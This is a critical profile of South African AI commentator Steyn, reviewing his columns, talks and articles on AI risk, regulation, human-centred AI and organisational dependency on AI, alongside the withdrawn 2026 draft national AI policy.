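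The South African government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026. It deliberately left the wording of many measures open so that industry and specialists could help define them, and it divided the work among several departments. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April after the news site News24 found that several academic journals cited in it were fictitious. He then appointed an expert panel led by Benjamin Rosman, who directs an AI research institute at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits University, *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa's AI policy panel*).

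The panel took effect on 1 May, according to the CSIR. Its members include Jabu Mtsweni, the CSIR's head of information security, and Marivate, co-author of the 2025 case study. Steyn is not among the members ITWeb named, and there is no known link between him and the withdrawn draft. The panel can only advise. ITWeb reported that its tasks include judging whether the draft's positions were sound and its evidence adequate, before the department releases a new version for public comment.

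## Newspaper columns and views on AI's risks

Steyn has commented on AI policy far more often as a columnist than as an adviser. His earliest known column for Business Day, *Artificial intelligence has quickly infiltrated our everyday lives*, appeared on 1 June 2021. It began with the age of the human species and the harm it has done to the climate. His feature on Amathuba AI, *Rocking the AI boat*, followed in September 2022. The title may have been the name of a regular series, but no other instalment is known.

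By 2023 Steyn was writing nearly every week. He read his articles aloud on his podcast, AI for Business, whose episode list includes a Business Day column for 14 of the 15 Wednesdays from 8 March to 14 June that year. His subjects included customer profiling, financial advice, higher education and brain-computer interfaces. He also wrote for the technology magazine Brainstorm. The pace left little room for depth. His column of 4 October 2023, *Beyond Sapiens AI and the creation of ‘homo artificialis’*, covers Neanderthals, gene editing, artificial organs, nanotechnology and superintelligence in roughly 500 words.

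The readings stopped that October, when he was more than four months behind with them. Since March 2024 the podcast has consisted mostly of his interviews, talks and webinars, according to the episode list on AI for Business. Many of the interviews grew out of columns. According to AI for Business, a column about AI in sport led to interviews in August 2024 on CapeTalk in English and, four days later, on RSG in Afrikaans, and he posted an interview with Business Day TV every Monday that month. The publicity probably helped his business. According to AI for Business's summary of a talk he gave to professional speakers that September, he said he earned 90% of his income from speaking.

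Steyn's regular column in Business Day has probably ended. The last known columns, on the government's AI policy framework and the shortage of women in technology, date from about August and September 2024. Business Day still called him a contributor in *How will the EU's AI act affect SA companies?* (2024). Pickworth introduced him only as an AI advocate and the founder of AIforBusiness.net in a Business Day podcast interview, *AI ethics and the law* (2026). HDS Entertainment still lists him as a regular contributor, which may be out of date. By February 2026 he was writing for ITWeb.

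### Hope and "horror"

Steyn probably made his bleakest forecast before any of these columns, in a speech to the IITPSA's Gauteng members. EngineerIT reported the speech without a date, but the same meeting elected the committee for 2021, so he most likely spoke in late 2020 or early 2021. He described one future with no scarcity, less suffering and even "the prevention of death", and another with mass surveillance, weaponised technology and implants that read people's thoughts. He called the dystopia "equally possible - and more likely".

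He gave no reason for thinking it more likely. Some of his examples, such as facial recognition, already existed, while others were speculative. He set no date by which anyone could check the forecast. His fear of surveillance was also hard to reconcile with his April 2020 suggestion to monitor job applicants.

In a June 2021 Business Day column, *Artificial intelligence has a place in the dusty streets of rural SA*, Steyn was more evenly divided. He hoped that AI would bring longer lives, new jobs and social equality, but felt "horror" at autonomous weapons, deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people) and the theft of personal data. He pointed out that all three harms had already begun.

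In November 2023, in *Is AI on a path to economic catastrophe?*, Steyn worried that AI could make financial systems too complex for anyone to understand. This could happen if, for example, many banks used similar models to manage risk, and the models led them all to sell the same assets on the same afternoon. In January 2025 he discussed the race between the United States and China on the radio. The episode notes from AI for Business record his fear of a "digital oligarchy" and "digital colonization", and his doubts that the American government and its partners could deliver Stargate, their $500 billion AI infrastructure project.

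In January 2026, Steyn told Pickworth that law firms could not wait for regulation before adopting safeguards. This warning was better grounded than most, because South African judges had reprimanded legal teams for filing papers with case citations that AI tools had made up. Lawyers can easily avoid this mistake by looking up each case before citing it.

He had given similar advice in March 2023, when he told an audience at Milpark Business School to treat the output of generative AI with professional scepticism and check it against other sources. According to Milpark, he also told them that ChatGPT kept no user data beyond a single session and that nobody else could see it. This answer was unsafe because ChatGPT was already saving users' past conversations, and a lawyer who believed him might have pasted in a client's confidential papers. He did add that people should generally not share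 sensitive information online.

### Regulation

Steyn told the Milpark audience that adequate rules often arrive only after a large-scale problem, and that South Africa had done almost nothing. Nine months later, in *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act can be a blueprint* (2023), he recommended the European Union's AI Act as a guide for African policy. The Act places stricter duties on riskier uses of AI and bans a few outright, but he noted that it excludes military uses. That is a large exclusion, since he had put weapons first in his list of horrors, and an African law on the same pattern would not cover them.

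In *From regulation to implementation*, Steyn, Prem and Serandos (2024) told African companies that adopting the EU AI Act was "not optional" because it applies outside Europe, with penalties of up to 7% of annual revenue. The Act applies only to companies with some connection to the EU market. It covers a South African firm whose chatbot serves European customers, an example ITWeb gives, but not a furniture shop that sells only in Gauteng. The column also recommends an international standard for AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, but misnumbers it as 24893.

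When the Act took effect in August 2024, Steyn wrote a Business Day column on its possible "dire consequences" for South African firms, which is linked in the notes to AI for Business' *How will the EU's AI act impact SA companies?* (2024). His two views are consistent, since a good law may be expensive for companies that have not prepared for it. The Act's duties take effect in stages. ITWeb gave February 2025 as the date for the first bans and August 2027 for some of the rules on high-risk systems. ISS Africa's *Why the EU’s new AI law matters for South African newsrooms* reports that the transparency requirements have since come into force.

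Steyn's fullest comments on AI regulation in South Africa come from a July 2024 interview with ITWeb. He said that a dictator could have an AI law tomorrow, but that a country as diverse as South Africa should move more slowly and include everyone. He also doubted that the state could enforce such a law. He called the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), the country's privacy law, "great legislation" but complained that cases against violators were slow and costly.

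The point about enforcement is sound and weakens his case for copying Europe. The AI Act requires companies to produce detailed technical documents, which somebody has to read. If the state struggles to punish an ordinary leak of customer data, it will find it even harder to prove that a bank's model is biased. Steyn offered no solution in the interview. ITWeb reported that a panel he chaired at a 2025 conference raised a related problem, that the national AI policy did not make clear what would happen to organisations that ignored its principles. The government has since withdrawn its draft policy, and a Bizcommunity headline gives January 2027 as the target for a new one.

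Steyn also told ITWeb that people talk too little about AI's effect on the environment, but he got his figures wrong. He said that training the model behind ChatGPT had used 1,078 kilowatt-hours of electricity and produced about 550 tonnes of carbon. That is about half a tonne per kilowatt-hour, whereas a coal-fired power station emits about a kilogram per kilowatt-hour. He probably meant megawatt-hours, which are a thousand times larger.

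### AI beyond human control

Steyn has written only briefly about AI systems escaping human control. In June 2023 Business Day published his column *Fears about AI apocalypse could be overblown* (2023), about a study in which most chief executives thought AI less destructive than some people assume. The study was probably a survey from that month's Yale CEO Summit. Egan reported on the survey's worried minority for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. The other 58% were not worried, according to Dubai Eye's *Top CEOs fear AI could pose a threat to humanity*.

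A 58% majority is little comfort on a question like this, since few people would board an aircraft if 42% of the engineers thought it could crash. But the respondents were chief executives, most of whom have no special knowledge of how AI systems behave, so the survey is better evidence of what executives think than of the danger.

He returned to the subject that October, in the column on "homo artificialis". He asked whether AI would remain benevolent or turn into a "rival", and recommended "humility and care". He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but mainly as a work about people merging with machines. Most of the book is instead about how anyone could control a machine far more intelligent than its makers if its goals turned out to be wrong. Steyn mentions only "unforeseen predicaments" and does not explain how an AI system might become a rival or how its developers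 could prevent it.

Most of his other warnings are about people building AI weapons, stealing data, dismissing their staff or trusting a chatbot too much. That emphasis suits his audience, because a manager in Johannesburg can do something about layoffs and overreliance on chatbots but very little about superintelligence.

### Human-centred AI and a bank loan

According to HDS Entertainment, Steyn's human-centred AI means considering what AI should do as well as what it can do. In his July 2023 column *AI requires balancing ethics and innovation*, he recommended ethical principles, review boards and "human-centred design". He gave the idea a more commercial meaning on the radio, in Thwala's *Episode 6*, where he described AI as a tool for making businesses more competitive and improving their decisions. Few companies would object to any of this, so it is more useful to judge the idea by what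 it would stop them from doing.

Steyn's March 2024 column, *Beyond algorithms*, ran under a subheading that described AI systems as "incapable of ethical decision-making". This would matter if, for example, a bank's system scored loan applicants out of 1,000 and refused everyone below 600. A shopkeeper who has never missed a payment might score 590 because her income is irregular. If the subheading is right and refusing her is an ethical decision, a person must make it. The bank could let the system approve loans but leave refusals to its staff.

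He takes a looser position in his February 2026 article for ITWeb, where he asks companies to keep people "in strategic control". Directors who choose the cut-off of 600 and study the results every quarter arguably have strategic control, even if the system refuses the shopkeeper without anyone at the bank reading her application. Banks would operate very differently under these two versions of human-centred AI, and Steyn is not known to have chosen between them.

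The strict version also depends on machines remaining incapable. In the March 2024 column, Steyn wrote that AI could not "yet" match human empathy in serving customers, which leaves open the possibility that it will. A human signature also may not help the shopkeeper much, because a loan officer who has to confirm 200 refusals a day will soon stop reading them.

Existing law is more specific than Steyn's principle about what a bank may not do. Section 71 of POPIA restricts decisions with serious consequences that rest solely on automated profiling, including profiles of a person's creditworthiness. A bank that refuses a loan this way must generally let the applicant contest the decision and explain enough of the logic behind it for her to do so. The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and requires human oversight. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, uses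 a bank with an AI credit-scoring system as an example of a "deployer", an organisation that uses AI built by someone else and has its own duties under the Act.

### The dependency argument

*Navigating the move from AI adoption to dependency* (Steyn, 2026) contains Steyn's most developed argument about risk. "Adoption is a choice; dependency is a constraint," he wrote, meaning that a dependent organisation can no longer easily make decisions or work without its AI systems. He argued that companies use AI widely, few have proper rules for it, staff come to rely on it habitually, and the organisation gradually loses its own judgement.

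For the first step, he cites an unnamed "industry snapshot" from 2025, in which more than 92% of South African businesses regarded AI as integral to their strategy. Large companies may well use AI heavily, but this figure measures what companies say about their plans and does not establish that they depend on it. It is also unlikely to describe businesses in general, given the slow progress that Makins saw among smaller companies. *Clinicians and artificial intelligence* (2026), an article in a South African medical journal, cites a September 2025 piece by Junck and Adams titled "One in three South Africans have never heard of AI".

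The second step is plausible, though Steyn again named no source when he wrote that only a minority of workplaces have even basic rules for AI. Bizcommunity's *AI's business opportunity comes with a catch* reports that Standard Bank and Stellenbosch University, which evidently see a similar problem, are developing a framework for businesses that adopt AI faster than they can manage its risks. But weak rules do not by themselves make a company dependent. A bank with excellent rules may depend on AI more than a careless one, because it has trusted the system with more of its work.

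Steyn then argues that once a system outperforms people on speed or volume, relying on it becomes "tempting − and then habitual", even where the situation calls for human judgement. The lawyers who used invented citations are a good example of the habit, although he does not mention them here. However, they were not dependent in his sense, since they could have immediately gone back to using the law library.

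An organisation that uses AI out of habit becomes dependent on it once the alternative is gone. A bank with 40 loan officers can switch off a faulty scoring system and carry on more slowly, but not if it has dismissed 35 of them. Job cuts are therefore the most obvious way for adoption to become dependency. Steyn had opposed such cuts for years, but the article does not connect them to dependency, which would have strengthened his case for keeping experienced staff.

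He cites no research for the last step, the loss of judgement, though some exists. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

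Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it do the work. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI in their jobs, a setting closer to the office work Steyn discusses. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about its output, but the survey relied on self-reports.

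These studies make it reasonable to worry about losing particular skills, but they don't show that a board of directors loses its judgement about strategy. That is Steyn's larger claim, and such a loss is much harder to measure.

Steyn supports his argument that companies are coming to depend on AI with forecasts that more than half of AI projects worldwide risk failing because of poor data, weak governance and misaligned incentives. These forecasts weaken his argument, because a company cannot come to depend on a system that never worked. Both trends could be real if official projects fail while employees quietly rely on chatbots, or if the systems that succeed take over important work, but Steyn does not explain how he reconciles them.

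He is more convincing about suppliers. He expects South African companies to run more AI in local data centres while still depending on foreign vendors and on models they cannot inspect. A data centre in Johannesburg does not help a company much if the American owner of the model it runs withdraws the model or doubles its price. On the radio in July 2024, he had discussed a good example of this dependence, the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of computers around the world. That failure had nothing to do with AI, but it shows what can happen when a critical system fails, which is a question he raises.

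The article also marks a change in his advice. In July 2023, in *An artificial intelligence strategy has become vital for business leaders*, he had promoted AI as able to reshape an entire organisation, under a subheading that recommended it for "every corner". In 2026 he wrote that "adoption was the easy part", although he had spent years telling companies how often they got adoption wrong.

His main remedy is "organisational reflexivity", meaning that executives should keep asking how AI affects their culture, strategy and appetite for risk. It is hard to tell whether a company has done this. He gave more practical advice in March 2023, when someone in the Milpark audience asked whether an "AI crash" could leave people helpless. He recommended backup systems, error detection and emergency plans. A bank could apply the same thinking to human judgement by having its loan officers decide one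 application in 20 without seeing the system's score. This would keep them in practice and let the bank see how often they disagreed with the system.
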